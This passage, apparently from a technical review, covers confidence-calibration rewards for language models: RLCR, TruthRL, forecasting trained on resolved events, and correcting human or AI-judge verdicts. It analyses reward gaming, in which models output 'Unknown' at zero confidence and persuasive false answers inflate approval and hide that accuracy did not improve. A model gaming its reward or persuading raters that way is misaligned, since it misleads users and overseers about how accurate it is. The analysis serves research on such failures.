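| Correctness minus twice Brier | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | Yes | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| RLCR | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | No | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier–log hybrid | $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | No | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

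When the Brier score was given twice the weight in the reward, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that the model will give up on questions where its chance of success is below 50%. Some of its outputs were "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, another mathematics set, so a developer who tested only there would have missed the problem.

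The developer didn't ask the model to answer "Unknown" at zero confidence, and the model stopped attempting questions that it could have learned to answer. One could see this behaviour as a crude form of abstention, since it misleads nobody. But a made-up answer at zero confidence gets the same reward, and it is a falsehood even if the reader can see from the stated confidence not to trust it.

By the theorem, a model gains nothing by failing under the hybrid reward, but the hybrid's accuracy on DeepMath was 33.1%, 20 points below that of plain correctness, so a sound incentive doesn't guarantee that training will go well. A gameable reward can also be safe in practice. When the researchers reduced the weight on log loss to about 0.19, a model could benefit from gaming the reward only at confidences below about 0.5%, and they saw no sign of gaming.

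Among the rewards that pass the test, a developer can choose one that discourages overconfidence more, underconfidence more, or both equally. RLCR penalizes a model equally for overstating its chance of being right by 10 points and for understating it by 10. Under the hybrid, a model with an 80% chance of being right loses about twice as much reward by stating 90% as by stating 70%. Tan and colleagues built families of rewards that can penalize either error more heavily. In most of their experiments, the trained models' average confidence shifted as predicted, with a reward for correctness alone producing the most overconfidence.

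All of these results concern the chance that the verifier will mark an answer right, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation. If a model is right 60% of the time, a verifier that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones will accept 52% of its answers. A proper scoring rule then teaches the model to state 52% confidence. If the marks came from human approval instead, the same reward would teach the model to predict how often people approve.

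### Charging for wrong answers

The second way to change the reward is to let the model abstain at no cost and subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues proposed this for tests, with the rule stated in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. Answering is then worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

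which simplifies to $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. At $t = 0.75$ it costs 3, so a model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 on average by answering, while a model with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which does not match the formula.)

Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. Stating the threshold avoids having to agree on a single value. The same model can do best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds that threshold.

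This scheme leads back to scoring rules. Imagine that the model states its confidence $c$ first and the tester then draws a threshold at random. If the threshold is below $c$, the model's answer counts under the rule above, and otherwise the model abstains. Let $w(t)$ be the relative frequency of each threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, right and wrong answers earn

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

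If all thresholds are equally likely, these integrals are $c$ and $c + \ln(1-c)$, which is the Brier–log hybrid. If low thresholds are more common, with $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, they are $1-(1-c)^2$ and $-c^2$, which is exactly RLCR. In effect, RLCR tests the model at many thresholds at once, with an average threshold of one third.

Tan and colleagues proved that every reward satisfying their weak conditions has this form, apart from constant bonuses for right and wrong answers. The bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the bonus for a wrong one. A reward for stated confidence therefore amounts to a collection of rewards for abstention, and a developer who chooses a scoring rule also chooses how much each level of caution matters.

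### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models with the simplest version of this idea. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

The effect depends on how the training algorithm compares a model's attempts at the same question. Suppose one attempt abstains and another gives a wrong answer. If the reward only separates right answers from everything else, both attempts score −1 and the model learns nothing from the pair. With three reward levels, the abstention scores higher, so the model shifts towards abstaining. If a third attempt is right, the abstention may fall below the group's average, and the model shifts away from it. The reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model can't answer and discourages it on questions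 it can.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it documents found by a search. The table shows its results on CRAG's test questions. "Supervised abstention" trains the model to reply "I don't know" to any question it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, always answering | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
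| Supervised abstention | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL more than halved the rate of wrong answers and gave more right answers than the untrained model. Wei and colleagues' truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 5.3 to 37.2. Compared with the two-level reward, TruthRL gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 20.1 percentage points fewer wrong ones.

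The three-level reward lowers accuracy more on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, the model trained with three levels was right on 15.0% of questions and wrong on 15.9%, compared with 26.1% and 73.7% for the model trained with two.

Supervised abstention also generalised badly. When Wei and colleagues tested the models on school mathematics problems, the one trained this way abstained on 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% before training to 2.4%. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning keeps adjusting to what the model can currently do, whereas the supervised labels reflect only what it could answer at the start. Adding these fixed labels to TruthRL's reward also lowered its truthfulness score, from 37.2 to 32.7.

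Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns $a$, answering has the higher expected reward only when $2p - 1 > a$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As the threshold rose, the rate of wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and the rate of abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. They conclude that a reward of zero is best because it gives the highest truthfulness score. But that score also counts abstentions as zero, so it favours the reward that matches it. If the score gave half a point for abstaining, the model trained with 0.5 would score highest, with 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with zero.

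An abstention reveals only whether the model's confidence is below the threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. On HotpotQA it matched RLCR's accuracy of 62.1%, but its ECE was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. They add that a model that has learned to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them and so have no chance to improve. A stated probability lets each user choose a threshold, so RLCR suits developers who don't know in advance how cautious their users need the model to be.

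### Confidence from inside the model and from its reasoning

A practical weakness of RLCR is that the model has to write its confidence as text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If it writes "95%" in almost every attempt, there are few lower values to reward.

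Fan and colleagues identified two further problems. First, the confidence number the model writes varies from one attempt to the next, and its variance adds directly to the average squared error. Training can remove this variance by making the model write the same number each time, but in practice models settled on a few values that they gave to both right and wrong answers. Second, training can score only the number the model wrote, and cannot calculate how a small change to the model would have changed it.

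Their method, CREDO, reads the confidence from the model's internal scores instead. After the answer, the model reaches a slot where two reserved symbols, here called H and L, can come next. If $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the scores that the model assigns to them, its confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

The stated confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly to reduce its squared error, as in supervised learning. The target is a mixture of whether this attempt was right and the share of all attempts at the question that were right. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer, giving more weight to attempts whose outcome was far from the stated confidence, such as confident mistakes.

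The gain is clearest when a user keeps only the most confident half of the answers. In mathematics, 98.6% of these were right with CREDO, 95.2% with RLCR and 92.7% with ordinary RLVR. In programming, the figures were 88.5%, 80.9% and 79.7%. CREDO's confidence also gives hundreds of different cut-off points, compared with 12 to 15 for RLCR.

Part of this advantage is available without retraining. When Fan and colleagues replaced each number the model wrote with the probability-weighted average of the numbers it might have written, AUROC improved for every method they compared. The RLVR model's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864. Sampling a single number had discarded some of the information about errors in the model's probabilities.

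Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary for questions with a fixed list of options. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer who knows the right option can use a proper scoring rule directly as the training loss, which leads to the same best policy as reinforcement learning without the sampling noise.

Lee and Lee looked for additional information in the model's reasoning. Their method, RL-ARC, asks for two numbers, the confidence $c_a$ that the answer is right and the confidence $c_r$ that the reasoning is sound. It starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a penalty, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$:

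- for a right answer, $\lambda_1 (c_a - c_r)^2$, which discourages high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning
- for a wrong answer, $\lambda_2 c_r^2$, which discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake

On subjects outside the training data, RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR with both Qwen2.5-7B (0.16 compared with 0.20) and Qwen3-8B (0.17 compared with 0.22). RL-ARC's accuracy was also about one point higher with both models.

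However, the combined reward is no longer proper. If both weights are 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of about 48%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps overconfident models but would hurt others. This can't explain all of the improvement, because the penalty for wrong answers reached an ECE of 0.15 when used alone, and in that case it doesn't change the best value of $c_a$.

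A single confidence also leaves out a lot when several answers are plausible. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended RLCR so that a model gives several answers at once, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, one trained model listed tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

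Puri and colleagues compared this with asking an RLCR model the same question three times. On a set of medical cases, the new model's lists contained more of the right diagnoses (a score of 0.77 compared with 0.65) and used about a third as much text. But its first answer was right in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the RLCR model, so the older method was better for a reader who wanted one diagnosis.

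## Training on predictions that events later settle

The experiments with RLCR and TruthRL used questions whose answers somebody already knew. Future events can supply labels for questions that nobody can answer yet. For example, a model might give a bill a 30% chance of passing by June. The label depends on whether the bill passes by then, so neither a rater's misunderstanding nor a persuasive argument from the model can change it. People only have to agree in advance on what counts as passing.

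A single outcome reveals little about how good a single forecast was. If a model gives a bill a 30% chance of passing and it passes, 30% may still have been the right estimate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that forecasts are calibrated only in aggregate. Training therefore needs thousands of settled questions and a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, as the reward.

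### Turning events into training data

Waiting for events would slow training down, so most researchers use events that have already happened but are too recent for the model to have read about. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a language model write questions from news articles.
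2. Choose a prediction date and collect only information from before it.
3. Have the model give a probability or, for an open-ended question, an answer and its confidence in that answer.
4. Look up the outcome.
5. Score the forecast and adjust the model.

One question from Chandak and colleagues was who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, came from a Guardian live blog published that day, and the model had access only to articles published at least a month earlier.

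Two variants change the fourth step. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes live training, in which the model searches for evidence on questions that are still open and receives its reward once they resolve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) sometimes uses the market price instead of the outcome, to approximate the true probability. A price is less noisy than a single yes or no, but it makes the label a human judgement again, so the model is trained to reproduce any misconception that traders share.

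### What the training achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 Polymarket questions plus roughly 100,000 questions written by a program. The reward was the negative Brier score. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions for the two best training algorithms. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
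|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the ReMax model made $52 on $433 staked, and o1 made $39. Almost all the ReMax model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance.

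The usual GRPO algorithm did worse because it divides the rewards for each question by their spread. Suppose a model makes two forecasts of the same event, one at 90% and one at 100%. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.01 and 0, so the 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, their rewards are −0.81 and −1, so the 100% forecast scores 0.19 lower. The 100% forecast therefore has the higher expected reward only when the event is more than 95% likely. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss equal, which lowers that threshold to 50%. With this division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

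Yes/no questions have a weakness as training data, because a model that reasons badly can still be right half the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B on 52,183 open-ended questions, along with 2,000 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, answered 33% of 302 test questions correctly and had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model about fifteen times its size. But gpt-oss-120b did clearly better on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

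The reward was RLCR plus an extra point for a right answer. With RLCR alone, the model answered "Unknown" at almost zero confidence on about 40% of questions. Under RLCR, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated at 10% confidence, earns only 0.01 on average, so training does little to encourage such guesses. The extra point raises this to 0.11. With it, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose without worsening the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone gave a worse Brier score than stating zero confidence every time would.

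Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes/no questions, with the Brier score as the reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, reports the results on a Metaculus scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The gain was only 3 points when the model did not have Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools. The post gives no calibration figures.

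Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (November 2026) described a newer Mantic system, trained from the model Inkling 2 Small. In Mantic's own test on 200 held-out questions, the system was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast.

### How test results become inflated

**Leaked answers.** More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' pipeline selected contained the answer. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The researchers had a language model rewrite the offending passages, then deleted any question that still contained the answer. Training on 10,000 questions that passed all their filters improved the model more than training on 30,000 questions with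 only the leaks removed.

Such filters can miss subtler hints. One test of the model included the question of who would give Harvard one week to produce records on its exchange visitors, which reveals that somebody would. Questions written from articles about what happened will tend to contain hints like this. Every model gets the same hints, so they affect comparisons between models less than they affect the 33% accuracy figure, which probably overstates how accurate the model would be on questions written in advance.

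Search engines can return articles that their publishers updated after the stated date, so the evidence may include later information. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly archives and stopped a month before each question's resolution date. That gap is not enough if a newspaper reports an event late. For about 30% of the test questions they checked, the recorded resolution date differed by more than a month from the date a model with search found. They removed questions that had resolved before the test period. Turtel and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 read the headlines and flag any that revealed later events.

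**Training on later events.** Turtel and colleagues made every test forecast after the last training question had resolved. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. Its model could therefore have learned about events that happened after the dates of its test forecasts, an advantage the commercial models in the comparison did not have. Mantic's post reports no check for this, so the model's narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro is weak evidence.

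Testing a model only on questions that have already settled can bias the results. Suppose a researcher collects settled questions in June, and many ask whether a company will be sold by December. Those questions will have settled only if the company has already been sold, so a model that always predicts a sale will look very accurate. Turtel and colleagues prevented this by keeping only test questions whose original closing date had already passed.

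**Correlated outcomes.** A model that guesses the winner of an election may also get ten related questions right. If $n$ questions come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $r$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent questions. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 questions are worth about 55. Turtel and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if all 1,265 questions were independent. Their best model's lead over o1 was only just statistically significant, so a modest correlation could remove it. *AlphaBet* (2026) puts all the questions about one event into the same part of the data, so that a model is never tested on an event it trained on. That prevents memorised outcomes from raising the score, but it doesn't create more independent events.

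Some questions have more than one right answer. If several companies invested in a start-up in July, for example, a question about which company did so is ambiguous. Other questions have their answers recorded before the event happens. If an article says where a conference will take place next year, a question writer may record the plan as the outcome, and a model then gets credit for repeating an announcement. Chandak and colleagues removed both kinds of question from the test set by hand but did not check the training set this way. One training question asks which country will host the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, but the training articles end in April, so the recorded answer can only reflect a plan.

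### Comparison with human forecasters

The Metaculus Cup is a contest open to people and machines. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the summer contest, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

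Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain ($p = 0.935$), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses another test to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, a method it acknowledges grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity, arguing that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does,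 even when the market is overreacting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection matters here because a system that copies a market price is repeating human judgement, even if the label is independent of it.

These contests give little evidence about training on outcomes, because most successful entrants seem to have relied on other methods. In March 2026, Mantic wrote that the best approach in tournaments had been an off-the-shelf model with software to gather evidence, and that to its knowledge nobody had trained those models for forecasting. Mantic's entries up to autumn 2025, one of which beat most of the professionals in the Cup, used no fine-tuning. One ForecastBench entrant combined commercial models with specially trained ones, but its score doesn't show how much each contributed.

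It is unclear whether either winner of the summer Cup had trained on outcomes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that by November 2026 the leading systems were usually specialised ones from start-ups, with general models about six months behind. That lead could come from training, better searches or averaging several forecasts. The before-and-after comparisons by Turtel and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues, and Mantic are much better evidence that training on outcomes helps, though none tested the best model available at the time.

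### Calibration elsewhere and the truth of the reasoning

Chandak and colleagues tested whether training on forecasts affects a model's confidence on ordinary questions. They gave OpenForecaster-8B three tests without any articles: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). Its calibration improved on all three. They suggest using the improved calibration to reduce hallucinations, for example by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". However, lowering the model's confidence on every answer could have had the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at spotting its wrong answers or that it knows more facts.

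They also checked whether its forecasts about events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance of happening should give it a 30% chance of not happening. Overall, inconsistencies fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another according to the main text, or by 15% and 4% according to the detailed results in the appendix. But inconsistencies between forecasts for an event and its negation rose by 46% and 37%. Training had scored each forecast separately, so the reward did not penalize contradictions between them.

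The reward also doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. On the Harvard question, the original model named Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, with 95% confidence. Late in training, the model correctly named Marco Rubio with 70% confidence, but explained that he had been Secretary of State in 2024, although he took office in January 2025. This false statement did not lower the reward, which depended only on the name and the confidence number. In another case, the model wrote that New York usually certifies a primary two to six weeks after the vote. It then predicted that a primary held on 24 June would be certified in mid-August, although six weeks after the vote was 5 August. The actual date was 15 July.

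*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a single realised outcome can lead to "outcome-rationalizing reasoning". When a forecast happens to come true, training reinforces whatever argument came before it. Averaging over thousands of questions corrects the probabilities, but it corrects bad arguments only when they lead to worse forecasts.

Turtel and colleagues included the explanation in their reward. Their scoring program deducted points if the explanation was missing or contained gibberish, and could add points for its quality. These rules helped keep the text readable. However, no later event settles whether an explanation is true, so a bonus for its quality again rewards the model for how its text reads.

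## Modelling how a person's verdict depends on the truth

For much of what a model writes, including its explanations, no program or later event can supply a truth label, so a developer has only people's verdicts. An evaluator model treats each verdict as evidence about the truth, like the result of an imperfect medical test. Rogan and Gladen published the basic correction for such a test's errors in 1978, for use in medical screening.

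### From approval to the probability of truth

In the simplest model, each answer is either true or false, and a person either approves it or doesn't. Two numbers connect the hidden truth to the visible verdict: $s$ is the chance that the person approves a true answer, and $a$ is the chance that they approve a false one. If $\theta$ is the share of answers that are true, the approval rate is

$$r = s\theta + a(1-\theta)$$

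The first term counts approved answers that are true, so the probability that an approved answer is true is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{s\theta}{s\theta + a(1-\theta)}$$

Solving the equation for the approval rate gives the share of true answers:

$$\theta = \frac{r - a}{s - a}$$

The denominator is the quantity $J$ that measures the quality of a verifier, and it must not be zero.

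Suppose half of a model's answers are true, and people approve 80% of the true ones (an assumed figure) and 41% of the false ones. They then approve 60.5% of all answers, and 66% of the answers they approve are true. Someone who knew only the approval rate, $s$ and $a$ could calculate the share of true answers as $(0.605 - 0.41)/0.39 = 0.5$.

A developer could use the same correction in training by replacing each verdict $h$, which is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, with $(h-a)/(s-a)$. This averages 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones. In the example, approval becomes worth 1.51 and disapproval −1.05. But approval still earns more than disapproval, so the language model's incentive is the same. If $s$ and $a$ were constant, this wouldn't matter, because the only way to gain approval would be to give more true answers. The simplest evaluator model therefore leaves out the problem with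 approval training, which is that some false answers are more convincing than others.

The correction is more useful for training confidence. If a model is trained to predict the corrected verdicts instead of the raw ones, and $s$ and $a$ are right for the question, squared error is lowest when the model's confidence matches how often its answers are true rather than how often people approve them.

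### Learning the error rates from truth labels

The direct way to learn $s$ and $a$ is to collect verdicts on answers that already have truth labels, then count how many true and false ones people approve. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the approximate variance of the resulting estimate of $\theta$, with $n_1$ true answers, $n_0$ false ones and $M$ further verdicts on unlabelled answers:

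$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-a)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{M} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 a(1-a)}{n_0}\right]$$

Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term. In the example, learning the error rates from 100 true and 100 false answers leaves a standard error of about 8 percentage points, however many verdicts the developer collects. If the developer instead took a random sample of 200 answers and counted how many were true, the standard error would be 3.5 points. To reach that precision by learning the error rates, the developer would need about five times as many truth labels.

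*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found the same problem with language models as judges. Calibrating the judge needed fewer labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and in none on a similar test with images. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 is mostly right on this test, so a judge that approved nearly everything would also look accurate.

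An evaluator model therefore usually reduces the number of truth labels needed only if a developer can reuse $s$ and $a$ on unlabelled answers. This requires people to be fooled equally often by labelled and unlabelled answers, which is doubtful if the unlabelled answers are to questions people don't understand.

### Why optimisation breaks a fixed evaluator model

The false positive rate $a$ depends on the false answers as well as on the person judging them. Suppose 30% of a model's false answers are polished and people approve them 90% of the time, while the other 70% are clumsy and people approve them 20% of the time. Then $a$ is 41%. If training raises the polished share to about 64%, $a$ rises to 65%, even though people would still judge each answer the same way.

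Wen and colleagues measured a change of this size, from 41.0% to 65.1%, in one of their reading experiments. The table shows the example at both rates, with half the answers true before and after training and $s$ still at 0.8.

| | $a$ | Approval rate | Approved answers that are true | Share of true answers inferred with $a = 0.41$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 60.5% | 66% | 50% |
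| After training | 0.651 | 72.6% | 55% | 81% |

A developer who kept the old evaluator model would report a 31-point gain in accuracy when there had been none. The developer could not detect the mistake from the approval rate, because the formula gives an impossible result only if approval is below 41% or above 80%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a language-model judge's error rates across models can give badly misleading estimates. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as judge and one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($s - a$ was 0.09), but it did better on Qwen's (0.38).

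Fiedler suggests checking whether $s - a$ differs between the models before applying the same error rates to both. That check would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, $s - a$ did not differ significantly and the models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Dividing by a small $s - a$ magnifies even a modest mismatch. Fiedler compared two separate models, but the same problem arises when comparing one model before and after training.

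Re-estimation would need a random sample of the current model's answers, with truth labels from a source that the model's arguments cannot sway. The developer would have to repeat this as training changed the model, and each round could need more labels than the last. With $a$ at 0.651, 200 labels give a standard error of 21 points, and getting it back to 8 points would take about 1,300. A developer who can obtain that many labels on current outputs could also use them directly as rewards.

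A safer way to combine labels with verdicts is prediction-powered inference, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reviews alongside the screening formula. It starts from the share of true answers in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar h_{\text{all}} - \bar h_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average truth label and $\bar h$ is the average verdict. In the version Fiedler tested, the weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the verdicts become less informative, so the estimate approaches one based on the labels alone. On the biology questions, the estimate correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5. The method needs separate labels for each model.

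### Learning the error rates from several raters

In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate error rates without truth labels when several people judge the same items. The method relies on agreement. If two raters err independently once the truth is fixed, the covariance of their verdicts is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_1, h_2) = \theta(1-\theta)(s_1 - a_1)(s_2 - a_2)$$

The raters can agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth. Two raters like the one in the example would agree on 59.8% of answers, compared with 52.2% by chance.

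Two raters are not enough to work out the error rates. Their verdicts form four possible patterns, whose frequencies supply three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: $\theta$ and two error rates for each rater. Three raters supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. The estimation then alternates between guessing the truth and guessing the error rates:

1. Start with a rough probability that each answer is true, such as the share of raters who approved it.
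2. Treat those probabilities as fractional truth labels and estimate $\theta$ and each rater's $s$ and $a$.
3. Use these estimates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each answer is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This works only if the raters err independently, their error rates are the same for every question, and most of them do better than chance. The last condition is necessary because swapping "true" and "false" throughout fits the verdicts equally well, so we cannot tell from the raters' agreement alone whether they are usually right or usually wrong.

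Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions when a model has learned to persuade. As an extreme case, suppose half the answers are true and three raters all approve the same answers, which include 80% of the true ones and 41% of the false ones. Because the raters always agree, in the best-fitting model all three are infallible and 60.5% of the answers are true. That model gives every approved answer a 100% probability of being true, although about a third of them are false.

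In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues for combining many judges, even weak ones. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because one can reverse its votes. If judges err independently and are each right 70% of the time, Li's theorem guarantees that combining 45 of them gives an error rate below 1%. In an experiment on RewardBench 2, a set of answer comparisons with known winners, combining all 174 judges gave a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five.

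Li used truth labels for half of each dataset to learn how far to trust the judges, so these results don't show that agreement alone is enough. Real judges also make overlapping errors, so 45 of them would be unlikely to reach the theorem's error rate. The errors of the nine frontier models, for example, overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

### Difficult questions and shared errors

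Raters share some errors because certain questions are hard for everyone. Suppose raters approve 10% of false answers to easy questions and 72% of false answers to hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The average is still 41%, but two raters would both approve a false answer 26% of the time, compared with 17% if their errors were independent. A model that assumes constant error rates would count the extra agreement as evidence of truth.

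Item response theory, which originated in educational testing, allows for difficulty. In Li's version, rater $k$ judges question $i$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct verdict}) = \sigma\bigl(b_k(u_k - d_i)\bigr)$$

where $u_k$ is the rater's skill, $d_i$ is the question's difficulty, $b_k$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. With $b_k = 1$ and a skill of 1, the rater is right 73% of the time at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 12% at difficulty 3. At the middle level the verdict is worthless, while at the highest the rater is reliably wrong. Li uses this model only to study where the judges' uncertainty comes from.

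Difficulty doesn't account for rater errors caused by the answer itself, as when an invented quotation convinces everyone. One could add a term for each answer's persuasiveness, but persuasiveness and truth both make every rater more likely to approve, so verdicts alone could not separate the two. That would require truth labels for at least some persuasive answers.

A question may also have no single right verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers ratings such as whether a comment is toxic, where "yes" and "no" can both be reasonable. Its model separates careless errors, real differences of interpretation, and the effect of forcing raters to choose one option. A hidden-truth model would count the raters' reasonable disagreements as errors. In a comparison of five commercial language models as toxicity judges,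 the usual way of checking judges against human ratings selected one that performed 34% worse than the judge selected by the paper's method.

### Calibrating a judge on imperfect human labels

Developers often use a language model as the judge and calibrate it with people's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the human label as the truth when estimating the judge's $s$ and $a$. If people make mistakes, the estimates describe how well the judge agrees with people rather than with the truth.

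An appendix to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* corrects for this. Let $s_H$ and $a_H$ be the person's rates and $s_J$ and $a_J$ the judge's. If the two err independently given the truth, the probability that both approve an answer is

$$P(\text{both approve}) = s_H\,s_J\theta + a_H\,a_J(1-\theta)$$

and the probability that only the judge approves it is

$$P(\text{only the judge approves}) = (1-s_H)\,s_J\theta + (1-a_H)\,a_J(1-\theta)$$

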